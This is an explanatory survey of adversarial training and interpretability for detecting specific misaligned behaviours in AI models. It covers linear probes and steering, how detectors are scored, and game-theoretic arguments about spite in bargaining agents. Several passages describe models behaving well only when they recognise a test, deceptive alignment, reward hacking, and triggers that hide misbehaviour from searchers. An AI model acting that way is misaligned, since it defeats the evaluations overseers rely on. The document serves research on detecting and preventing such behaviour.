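# Adversarial training and interpretability for detecting and reducing specific misaligned behaviours in AI models

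## The behaviours, the two methods and how detection is scored

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it looks for ways to train or supervise models that would improve their behaviour in general. A narrower line of work tries to detect or remove one bad behaviour, such as deception, cheating on tasks or spite towards other agents. This work uses two families of methods. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that trigger the behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. In interpretability, researchers study the model's internal workings, in this case to find signs of the behaviour that may not appear in its output.

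"Misaligned behaviour" means conduct that a model's developers or users did not want and would not approve of, and that comes from the model's dispositions rather than a lack of skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful output misaligned when it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse, meaning some factor in the model or its training. If a model tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, but nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. On this definition, a model can be misaligned without having a plan or ill will, for example if it habitually agrees with users because human raters rewarded agreement.

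### Act, disposition and preference

Suppose two companies each run an AI agent that bids for freight contracts on the same marketplace. The first company's agent files a false complaint against its rival, and the marketplace suspends the rival for a week. What should the first company try to fix?

The problem may be just the act itself. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour on different runs, and the false complaint may have been a rare result. In that case, the company could block false complaints with a filter and do nothing more.

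If the agent repeatedly damages rivals, by whatever means the situation offers, it has a disposition to do so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines dispositions as a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for much the same thing and contrasts it with capability, since an agent may be able to write a false complaint but never write one.

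Measuring a disposition takes many trials, and the resulting rate is easy to misread. Kaplan asks how to interpret a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. Two runs of an unchanged model can also differ, so the rise means little until someone has measured how large those chance differences are. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that a single summary rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. If the freight agent sabotages rivals in half of all auctions and never in joint deliveries, its overall sabotage rate depends mostly on how many of the test situations are auctions.

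A preference may underlie the disposition. The agent might harm its rival because harm wins contracts, or because it values the rival's loss for its own sake. Both motives produce the same behaviour while harm is profitable. They produce different behaviour when harm is useless or expensive, because an agent that values the rival's loss will give up some of its own company's profit to cause it. This preference is called spite. It is one of the conflict-prone preferences, which make an agent more willing to accept a damaging conflict instead of a settlement. Saying that a model has a preference in this sense means that a particular pattern explains its choices, and doesn't require that the model feel anything. The claim is useful if it predicts the model's choices in untested situations.

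According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), early studies relied mainly on survey-style questions, which measure a model's stated preferences, and more recent ones have moved to revealed preferences, the choices models make in detailed scenarios. Choices are better evidence, but the same well-behaved answer can have different causes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists some of them: a stable representation of the relevant value, a response to cues that a test is under way, a shortcut that earned reward in training, and strategic deception. Any of these could explain why the freight agent repeatedly deals fairly.

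### Training and activations

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons", joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, human raters or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores are only a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the intended task.

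Nobody writes a model's dispositions into its weights by hand, and training on one subject can change its behaviour on another. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The model can write out step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought") before it answers. With that reasoning switched on, its answers to questions about self-interest and human oversight looked unaffected until the training data were 90% harmful. With the reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. This is one small model with a deliberately induced fault, but it is a clear example of a disposition that changed with almost no sign of it in the model's behaviour under one ordinary setting.

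Kaplan also looked at the model's activations, where the shift was visible all along. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. They are computed anew for every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. For each word or word fragment, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights and so require access to them.

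### The two methods

Adversarial training repeats a cycle of testing and training. The freight company would start with a description of the conduct it wants to remove and a judge, human or AI, that can recognise it. Human testers, a second language model or an optimisation algorithm then generate situations that might lead the agent to harm a rival. The agent acts in each one, the judge marks the failures, and developers train the agent to deal fairly in those situations. The search then starts again on the updated agent, because it no longer fails in the old situations. Developers hope the agent learns to deal fairly in general rather than memorising the situations it was trained on.

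Eventually the search stops finding failures. Shah and colleagues point out that the model may then be aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect. They therefore advise developers to check a model with techniques they didn't use to train it. A model could also have a trigger that no searcher can construct. In their example, a model misbehaves only when the input contains the prime factors of some huge number, which are easy to verify but practically impossible to find. One proposed workaround is to search over activations as well as inputs, putting the network directly into the state that the trigger would have caused.

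On the interpretability side, the simplest tool is the linear probe. It takes the activations at some layer, written as a vector $a$, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot a$$

If the score $s$ passes a threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. Researchers choose $w$ by fitting it to labelled examples. Such a simple method can work because networks often seem to represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations. This hypothesis has considerable evidence behind it but has not been proven. Running a probe also takes very little extra compute, since the network has already processed the text.

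A probe finds a correlation. Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The freight agent's activations might well represent "a rival is suffering a loss" whenever that is true, because the agent has understood the text it is reading. A probe for that property would fire just as readily when the agent reads about a rival's bankruptcy in the news.

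Steering goes further by changing the model's activations while it runs. Researchers take a direction $v$ that seems to correspond to a trait and replace the activations $a$ with $a + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it. Researchers can also remove the direction altogether. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, that is evidence that the direction influences behaviour and does not merely accompany it. But steering too strongly can ruin the output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), one model returned empty responses at certain settings. Steering experiments therefore also need to check ordinary performance, since an agent might stop harming its rivals only because it has stopped doing anything.

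To test these tools, researchers need models whose bad behaviour they already know. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a specific bad behaviour, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. For example, researchers could train the freight agent to sabotage rivals only on Fridays, then check whether a probe detects the behaviour or adversarial training removes it. However, a planted behaviour may be represented differently in the network from one that arises by accident, which could make it easier or harder to find.

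### Scoring a detector

Three measures describe how well a detector, such as a probe or an AI judge that reads transcripts, works. The *detection rate*, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful transcripts that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful.

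A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector can reach 100% by flagging everything. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the task was to decide whether an agent had made a decision that its user ought to hear about. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw records, flagged 90% of the cases that warranted disclosure, but also 88% of those that did not.

Even a good pair of rates can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Take a million transcripts of which 1 in 10,000 is bad, and a detector that catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. There are 100 bad transcripts, and the detector finds 95 of them. There are 999,900 harmless ones, and it flags 9,999 of those. Out of 10,094 flags, 95 are right, a precision of about 0.9%. In general, with base rate $p$ (the share of cases that are bad), detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$:

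$$\text{precision} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half bad and half harmless. The company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,500 to make even half of the detector's flags correct at the lower base rate.

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when most alerts are false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch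 80% of them. Several detectors in that study also gave more false alerts on harmless cases chosen to be hard than on ordinary ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, since the true one is seldom known.

Some papers use a measure that depends on both the detector's performance and the model's behaviour. The "undetected deception rate" in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) is the share of all responses that are deceptive and escape the detector. It falls if the detector improves or the model lies less. In the million-transcript example, the corresponding rate is 5 in a million, although the detector misses 1 in 20 bad transcripts.

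A detector with low precision can still be useful, depending on what happens after it flags a transcript. Shutting down an agent over a flag that is 99% likely to be wrong would be absurd, but sending the transcript for a second look may be fine. Shah and colleagues propose this kind of layered monitoring, in which a detector that uses little compute and misses little passes its flags to slower, more precise ones. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 10,094 flagged transcripts, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two detectors err independently, which is optimistic if both wrongly flag the same odd-looking but innocent transcripts.

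### When the model recognises the test

All of these scores come from test cases, and they carry over to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make that assumption false. The freight agent might recognise staged auctions by tell-tale signs and deal fairly in all of them, then return to sabotage in the real marketplace. More test cases of the same sort would not help, since the agent would recognise those too.

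The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. It reproduces chains of thought in which OpenAI's o3 model speculated that its strange instructions were part of a test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

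Counting such remarks probably understates the problem. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues examined, a linear probe could tell test prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style and subject, however, and a probe may detect that difference even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. Still, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it took the situation for real.

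Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results the most, because an agent that behaves well in a staged auction may behave differently when it isn't being watched. If the agent sabotages its rival, the tester has still learned that this can happen.

### What each kind of study can answer

Behavioural tests put models in staged situations and measure how often a behaviour occurs there. With the reservation just described, the results can also suggest how often it occurs elsewhere. Training experiments compare a model before and after training to see whether a behaviour can be trained away. The most informative comparison uses situations that the search never produced. Experiments on internals test whether activations carry a usable sign of the behaviour, and whether changing them changes what the model does.

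In all of these, the researchers know what they are looking for. In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it without knowing what it is. Investigations of real systems start from misbehaviour that nobody planted. They are the closest to the problem developers face, but there is no known answer to check the findings against, so an investigator who has found one cause can't easily tell whether there was another.

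## Theory: why conflict-prone preferences are a target

Much of the argument for targeting spite comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Its researchers start from the risk of conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems roughly as capable as people across most tasks). AGIs might one day bargain over resources on behalf of companies or governments, or for their own goals, and failed bargaining could lead to something like a war. The researchers argue that certain preferences make such conflict more likely, and that developers may be able to prevent those preferences even if they fail to align the system as a whole.

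### Why rational agents fight

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. It's not obvious why intelligent agents would ever end up in one. Clifton gives three main reasons, building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why states go to war: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination.

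Suppose two freight agents have to divide a contract worth 100. If they can't agree, they fight with sabotage and complaints. A fight costs each of them 20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole contract, so fighting is worth $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ to each. Any split that gives agent 1 between 30 and 70, a range 40 wide, is therefore at least as good for both as fighting.

They may still fight if one of them has private information. Say agent 2's cost of fighting is either 20 or zero, and agent 1 doesn't know which. Agent 1 can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A demand of 50 is safe, because agent 2 expects at most 50 from a fight, even if its cost is zero. Agent 2 will accept a demand of 70 if its cost is 20, but otherwise it will fight, and the fight is worth 30 to agent 1. Demanding 70 therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever agent 1 thinks there is more than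 a 50% chance that agent 2's cost is 20. If agent 1 is 60% sure of this, it will demand 70, and if its estimate is accurate, the two will fight 40% of the time. Agent 2 could prevent this by proving what its cost is, but it may be unable to, or the proof might expose some weakness.

Two agents can end up fighting even when both know everything, if one of them can't commit to a deal. Suppose agent 2 is growing stronger and can reopen any deal next year, when it would win 95% of fights. Fighting would then be worth 75 to agent 2, so agent 1 could expect a share of at most 25. Fighting now is worth 30 to agent 1, so it does better to fight now. Both would prefer a binding promise of an even split, but agent 2 can't bind itself, and it will have reason to break the promise once it is stronger.

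Miscoordination happens when agents commit to incompatible demands. Each might commit to taking 60, betting that the other will demand less. Being better at making commitments doesn't solve this, since an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what the other has done.

AGIs might be better than people at avoiding such fights. They could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton doubts that this will always be enough. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do either of these things, or might fear falling behind while they build more transparent successors. Improving these abilities could also backfire, because an agent whose commitments are more credible may make more threats. This is one reason to work on preferences instead.

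### How preferences narrow the range of settlements

Now suppose that each freight agent is spiteful, and values its own share minus $a$ times the other's. With $a = 0.5$, an agent would pay 1 to make its rival lose anything more than 2. A fight leaves each side with 30 on average, so it is worth $30 - 30a$ to a spiteful agent. Agent 1 accepts a share $x$ if

$$x - a(100 - x) \geq 30 - 30a, \quad \text{which means} \quad x \geq \frac{30 + 70a}{1 + a}.$$

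The same calculation for agent 2 gives the most that it will concede.

| Weight on the rival's loss ($a$) | Least agent 1 accepts | Most agent 2 concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 62 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

At $a = 1$, an even split is the only acceptable division left, and for larger $a$ the agents prefer fighting to any division. The fight destroys as much as before, but each agent counts the other's losses as partial compensation for its own.

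The narrower range makes all three causes of conflict worse. In the private-information case, a spiteful agent 1 with $a = 0.5$ will risk the demand of 70 once it is 40% sure, while a selfish one must be 50% sure. In the commitment case, a selfish agent 1 attacks early only if it expects agent 2 to win more than 90% of fights next year, while for the spiteful one the threshold is about 77%. In the miscoordination case, there is less room for error. Two selfish agents would both accept a proposal that misses the even split by 10, but two agents with $a = 0.5$ would not.

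If the two agents have different weights, some settlement remains possible as long as the product of the weights is no more than 1. So in this example, removing the spite from one agent is enough to keep a settlement possible, however spiteful the other is. This matters in practice because a developer usually controls only one of the agents.

Clifton calls preferences with this effect conflict-prone. At the extreme, an agent might care only about minimising another's utility, so that it loses nothing from conflict. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely and is more concerned with milder versions.

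In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count a preference as spiteful even if it applies only under some conditions. Their examples are a general wish to harm others, vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong, and spite towards a particular group. In *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (2011), Konrad and Morath modelled a contest between two groups and found that evolution can sustain both altruism within a group and spite towards its rival. An agent that treats its own developer's other agents well might therefore still be spiteful towards a competitor's.

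Other preferences narrow the range of acceptable deals without involving ill will. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than settle for anything but its preferred deal. Two such agents with different preferred deals behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Excessive concern for honour or status can make an agent accept large losses to avoid backing down.

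Risk-seeking works differently, because it makes the gamble itself attractive. In the freight example, a fight leaves an agent with either 80 or −20. An agent whose utility is the square of its distance above the worst outcome values the fight at half of $100^2$, or 5,000, and would need a share of about 50.7 to match that. Two such agents can't settle, even though neither cares what happens to the other. If utility were the square root of that distance instead, the agent would be risk-averse and would accept a share as small as 5. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AI companies try to make their systems risk-averse about resources, because a misaligned but risk-averse AI may prefer a reliable payment for cooperating to an uncertain rebellion. Risk aversion would not restrain a system that was nearly certain to win.

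### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways a spiteful bidding agent might arise even though nobody would set out to train one. The most straightforward is that harming others is a *direct proxy for reward*, and their main example is selection on relative performance.

Suppose developers train two bidding agents together and keep the one with the higher score. Each would normally score 50 points. If one gives up 5 points to sabotage the other and lower its score by 20, they finish with 45 and 30, and the developers keep the saboteur. If the developers had used a fixed pass mark instead, the sabotage would only have lowered the saboteur's chances of passing.

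The size of the pressure depends on how many agents compete. If each agent's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, then with $N$ agents the weight on any one rival is $a = 1/(N-1)$. Training with two agents gives $a = 1$, which leaves a single possible settlement in the bargaining example. Training with three gives $a = 0.5$. With 41 agents, $a = 0.025$ and the range of possible settlements is about 38 wide, almost as wide as for selfish agents.

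Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, describes the same problem in tournaments for game-playing programs in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose a program can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any itself. It has no reason to do so if the contest is for total points, but if the contest is for rank, it would even give up a few of its own points for the chance. Oesterheld notes that this incentive weakens as the number of entrants grows, but if only two have a realistic chance of winning, a match between them is effectively zero-sum again.

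Biologists have studied this logic in animals, and their findings both support the analogy and limit it. They usually start from a rule due to W. D. Hamilton, by which natural selection favours a behaviour when

$$-C + RB > 0.$$

$C$ is how much the act reduces the actor's reproductive success, $B$ is how much it increases the recipient's, and $R$ is their genetic relatedness. A harmful act has a negative $B$, so if it also reduces the actor's reproductive success, it can spread only if $R$ is negative, meaning that the recipient is less genetically similar to the actor than some reference group is. Hamilton pointed out that if the reference group is the whole population, including the actor, an individual's relatedness to the others is negative, especially when the population is small. In the simplest case it is $-1/(N-1)$, the negative of the quantity in the relative-score example.

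Several later papers concluded that spite towards everyone could evolve in small populations. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, show that this misclassifies the behaviour. An animal that harms others at random reduces the competition that it and its offspring face, and in a small population it receives a large share of that benefit. Once they count this benefit, the animal gains overall from the harm, so the behaviour is selfish. On their analysis, spite in Hamilton's sense requires an animal to direct harm specifically at less related individuals.

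This does not entirely undermine the case about AI, because biologists call an act spiteful based on its effects on reproduction, while Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful based on its motive. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite, which is extraordinarily rare, from psychological spite. Selection could in principle instil a real desire to harm others because harming them is advantageous, but it could equally instil a desire to win, with harm as a means. The evolutionary models give good reason to expect training on relative scores to produce harmful behaviour, but much weaker reason to expect it to produce an agent that still wants to do harm when it gains nothing from it.

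The other route with a developed theory is spite as a *commitment device*. If others know that an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give way. When only agent 1 in the freight example is spiteful, with $a = 0.5$, the possible settlements range from 43.3 to 70. If the agents settle in the middle, agent 1 gets 56.7 instead of 50.

Economists model how preferences are selected by letting agents act on their preferences while selection acts on the resulting payoffs. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price is 30 minus their combined output. Two selfish firms earn 100 each. If one firm is known to be spiteful, putting a weight of $a = 1/3$ on the other's losses, it produces more and the selfish firm cuts back. The spiteful firm then earns 108 and the selfish one 81. If both are spiteful, they earn about 84 each. Each firm therefore earns more by being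 spiteful whether or not the other is, but both earn less than if neither were. In this model, selection settles on a weight of exactly 1/3.

The result depends on the firms being able to see each other's preferences. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* finds that spite is stable under a wide range of conditions, but that only selfish preferences are stable when information is incomplete. The models also leave out the obvious defence of picking an output and sticking to it regardless of what the other firm is like. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add that option in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* and find that spite is no longer the only stable outcome. When they also add a small penalty for the effort of working out a best response, the fixed choice becomes the only stable outcome.

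Spite returns in their simulations when agents have to play more than one game. An agent with fixed choices then needs a separate choice for each game, while a single rule such as "maximise my payoff minus a fraction of theirs" can cover all of them. If extra choices are penalised heavily enough, agents with the single rule do better. In one simulation, some of the games were strongly competitive and the rest mildly cooperative. Agents became spiteful even when competitive games were a small minority, and raising their share above about a tenth made little further difference. A general-purpose AI trained in many environments resembles this case more than the single-game one. But the simulated populations had only ten players, who all played the same two games in proportions set by the researchers, and ordinary training adjusts one network's weights instead of selecting among competing agents.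 The result is a reason to check the mix of training environments, but it doesn't establish how much competition is too much.

An AI could also acquire spite by *imitating people*, even without competition between AIs. People often retaliate when it does them no good, for instance against a partner in an economic game whom they will never meet again. A model trained to reproduce this behaviour may learn the motive along with it. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much of the other side's gain must come at their expense, and Clifton points out that an AI could mistake this error for spite.

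Finally, spite might come from *faulty generalisation*. Macé and colleagues suggest human vengefulness as a possible example. Punishment can deter someone from harming you again, but people choose punishments more by how well they fit the offence than by how much they deter. An AI might similarly learn to value punishment for its own sake because that is simpler than learning when punishment is useful.

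### Changes to training, and what they would miss

Each of these routes suggests a change that developers could make. Macé and colleagues propose rewarding agents for benefiting others and selecting them on absolute scores. For tournaments, Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, but the organisers rank it only within its own, so no program gains a place by hurting an opponent. The drawback is that each program plays about half as many opponents, so the organisers learn less about how good it is.

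A result from biology helps explain why the split works. Gardner and West (2004) found in *Spite and the scale of competition* that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed that individuals compete with the same neighbours they interact with. Oesterheld's scheme separates those an individual competes with from those it interacts with.

Developers could also change the training environments by replacing zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues make an exception for Debate, a proposed alignment method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, because it relies on competition. They would also remove games in which more effort by one player makes effort less worthwhile for the other, as in the example of the two firms, because such games can favour spite as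 a commitment device. When models learn by imitation, developers could tell human demonstrators how to behave in negotiations and disputes, and filter out examples of pointless retaliation.

These changes all depend on knowing in advance what causes spite. Faulty generalisation is hard to prevent in this way, and one possible form of it would not show up in ordinary training. Suppose two agents play a long repeated game. Each earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5. Both follow *grim trigger*, a policy of cooperating until the other agent defects and then defecting forever. Neither wants to set off the punishment, so neither defects and the punishment never happens.

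The training score is then exactly the same as for a much milder policy. Punishing for two rounds would already be enough to deter, because a defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. An agent that would spend everything it had on ruining a defector would score the same too. The difference appears only when something goes wrong after training. If one agent defects by accident, two rounds of mutual defection cost each of them 4 points, while grim trigger costs each of them 2 points in every round that remains. (This is a toy example. Real training usually involves some random exploration, which would set off the punishment now and then.)

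Clifton proposes developing adversarial training and interpretability methods specifically for conflict-prone behaviour, and Macé and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. In the repeated game, the searcher would play the defector and stage betrayals, accidents and insults. Training would penalise any punishment harsher than deterrence requires. The search has a reasonable chance of success because the trigger is an ordinary event that a tester can think of, unlike a trigger such as the prime factors of a huge number.

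Even so, Lukas Finnveden warns in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that fine-tuning might produce a "shallow" correction that covers only the kinds of case developers can test, whereas the situations that matter most are ones in which people no longer have full control. Finnveden suggests comparing models that had quite different training, such as some trained only on zero-sum games and others that also played cooperative ones, to see which develop spite in the first place. Such differences seem more likely to carry over to new situations than a correction applied at the end of training.

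Interpretability might reveal a disposition to punish that no searcher has triggered. It might also show why an agent punishes, but a probe alone would not be enough for this. Researchers would have to show that the rival's loss itself drives the decision, for example by removing the network's representation of that loss and checking whether the agent stops punishing in cases where punishment serves no purpose.

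### Telling spite from deterrence

Motive matters because developers don't want an agent that never punishes. If the freight agent never punished broken agreements, other agents would soon stop keeping agreements with it. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has good tests for spite or a clear account of what counts as strong evidence of it.

Testing whether an agent still punishes when punishment can't deter anyone, say in a final encounter that nobody else will hear about, is not a reliable way to detect spite. A spiteful agent that suspected a test might let the offence go, as a purely calculating agent would. An agent without spite might still punish, because deterrence often works best if an agent commits in advance to punishing and then follows through even when it no longer gains by doing so.

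Other situations separate the two better. An agent that punishes only to keep a commitment has no reason to give something up to harm a rival that has done nothing wrong, or to choose a harsher punishment over a milder one that deters equally well. A generally spiteful agent would do both. Vengefulness is harder to detect because a vengeful agent also leaves the innocent alone. A good test for it would have to vary how severe and how useful the punishment is while keeping the offence the same.

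### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

If spite can win an agent better deals, removing it may make that agent's deals worse. Suppose both freight agents have $a = 0.5$ and would settle in the middle of the range, at 50 each. The first company then removes its own agent's spite, so the range runs from 30 to 56.7 and the middle is 43.3. The company loses 6.7 each time the agents would have settled anyway, and gains 13.3 each time the change prevents a fight. Even if the change prevented every fight, the company would gain on average only if more than a third of negotiations had been ending in fights.

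The two sides together do better by settling, though, since a settlement shares out 100 and a fight leaves only 60. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) examines groups in which everyone is equally altruistic or spiteful towards the others. More altruism raises the group's total payoff or leaves it unchanged at stable equilibria, but can lower it at unstable ones. This suggests that reducing spite everywhere would be fairly safe for the group, but it doesn't address the risk to a company that has to reduce spite in its own models before others do.

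Macé and colleagues take the objection seriously but expect the effect to be small. An opponent can exploit the change only if it notices. It may know little about what shaped the agent's preferences, or may have settled on its own commitments beforehand. If the opponent doesn't notice, the first company's agent gets the same offers as before and accepts more of them. They add that the intervention matters most where alignment has failed, and in that case the exploited agent has goals people don't share. On balance they judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

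This reply is in some tension with the argument that AIs might become spiteful because spite works as a commitment device. Spite works that way only if others can see it, so the argument is weaker the less visible an AI's preferences are. The worry about relative scores and imitation remains, since neither depends on visibility. Visibility may also change over time. If AGIs learn to inspect copies of each other, as Clifton suggests they might, they will see which rivals have lost their spite. The reply is therefore more convincing for today's opaque systems than for the more advanced ones that motivate the research.

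### Would the change last?

Successful alignment would presumably remove unwanted spite along with other faults, so Macé and colleagues expect targeted work to make the most difference where alignment fails. But it is unclear why developers who can't control what a system wants in general could control this part of it. The hope is that preferences are more stable than other aspects of behaviour, because an agent generally acts to protect what it values. Whether early training can shape those preferences depends on *path-dependence*, the extent to which the course of training, and not just its final objective, determines a model's final goals.

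If path-dependence is high, a model first picks up rough motivations that help it earn reward, and some of these later harden into a more coherent goal. By then the model may understand that it is in training and behave well only so that it can pursue the goal later. Developers would have to remove a motivation such as "harm others when they cross me" before it hardens. This requires predicting which motivations training will produce and how they will combine into a final goal. Macé and colleagues say they would abandon this approach if research showed either prediction to be impossible, for example if models that began with many harmful motivations never ended up valuing harm.

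In this scenario, adversarial training that starts after the goal has become hard to change may only teach the model to hide its spite in the situations that the searcher finds. Interpretability would be more useful at that stage, provided that the goal can still be read from the model's activations.

If path-dependence is low, early training has no special influence on the model's final goal, which depends on what the whole training process rewards and which solutions are easiest for the network to learn. Developers could still reduce spite by removing relative scoring throughout training, even if the objective is wrong in other respects. But this works only if the model adopts something like the goal that training rewards. If networks instead tend towards deceptive alignment, in which a model with some unrelated goal behaves well to get through training, making the objective less competitive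 would not determine that goal.

In 2023 Macé and colleagues did not know which of these pictures was more accurate. They weren't confident that anyone could reduce spite in a misaligned AI, but thought that existing knowledge didn't rule it out and that some of the changes would take little effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk's experimental work has since turned to personas, bundles of correlated traits that may explain how a language model's behaviour carries over to new situations. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, it recently decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. The traits it studies include spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

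## Behavioural tests: do current models show conflict-prone behaviour?

Economists test people for spite with money-burning games, in which a player can pay to destroy some of another player's money. Similar games could test AI agents for spite, as long as the test rules out other reasons for doing harm. So far researchers seem to have run only parts of such a test on language models. Most of the evidence on conflict-prone behaviour comes from simulated crises, in which a model plays or advises a national leader.

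### Separating spite from other motives

Suppose each freight agent holds 100, and one of them can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money. It chooses once, in secret, and the two never deal with each other again. (This experiment is hypothetical.) If the agent values its own money minus $a$ times the other's, it gains $5a - 1$ by paying, so it pays if $a$ is above 0.2. Researchers could measure $a$ more closely by varying how much the payment destroys. An agent that pays 1 to destroy 5, but won't pay 1 to destroy 3, has an $a$ between 0.2 and 0.33.

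Revenge, deterrence and dislike of inequality can also make an agent pay, so researchers would repeat the choice under other conditions. In the injury condition, the second agent takes 20 from the first, and the researchers then restore both balances to 100. Otherwise the injured agent would also be poorer, and researchers couldn't tell whether it was reacting to the injury or the inequality. In the repeated condition, the agents play many rounds and see each other's choices. In the unequal conditions, the choosing agent starts with 50 and the other with 150, or the reverse.

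| Motive | Secret, equal sums | Secret, after an injury | Repeated and visible | Starts poorer | Starts richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General spite | pays | pays | may hold back to avoid retaliation | pays | pays |
| Revenge | doesn't pay | pays | pays after an injury | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |
| Deterrence | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays after an injury | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |
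| Dislike of having less | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays when behind | pays | doesn't pay |

The last row follows a standard economic model in which a player loses $\alpha$ for every unit by which it is behind. If an agent starts with 50 against the other player's 150, paying 1 leaves them with 49 and 145. This shrinks the gap by 4, so paying is worthwhile if $\alpha$ is above 0.25. For an agent that starts richer, paying only widens the gap.

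The table leaves out an agent that only wants to finish first. It would pay when the sums are equal, since it would then lead 99 to 95, but it has no reason to pay when it already leads by 100. Paying when far ahead is therefore the strongest sign of spite in this design. The deterrence row assumes the agent hasn't committed in advance to punishing, since an agent that had might also pay in secret.

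Experiments on people show how much the design of a test matters. In many money-burning games, players could do harm for free, or could choose only between doing harm and doing nothing. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* avoids both flaws. Its 346 participants could spend points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times as much. The researchers had predicted that 10% to 40% would do harm, but only 8.4% did, while 66.5% helped. Even 8.4% may be too high, because 7 of the 16 harmful players who later answered a question about what they had done got it wrong, whether from confusion or embarrassment. A test for models also needs an option to help, and it needs a check that the model has understood the rules, since models can misread them too.

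How the other player got the money may also matter. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used the same price, paying 1 to destroy 5, but its players were people, who could cut the bonuses of others who had relied on a language model. The study tested whether people would destroy money they considered undeserved. A test for spite should therefore make clear that the other agent earned its money fairly.

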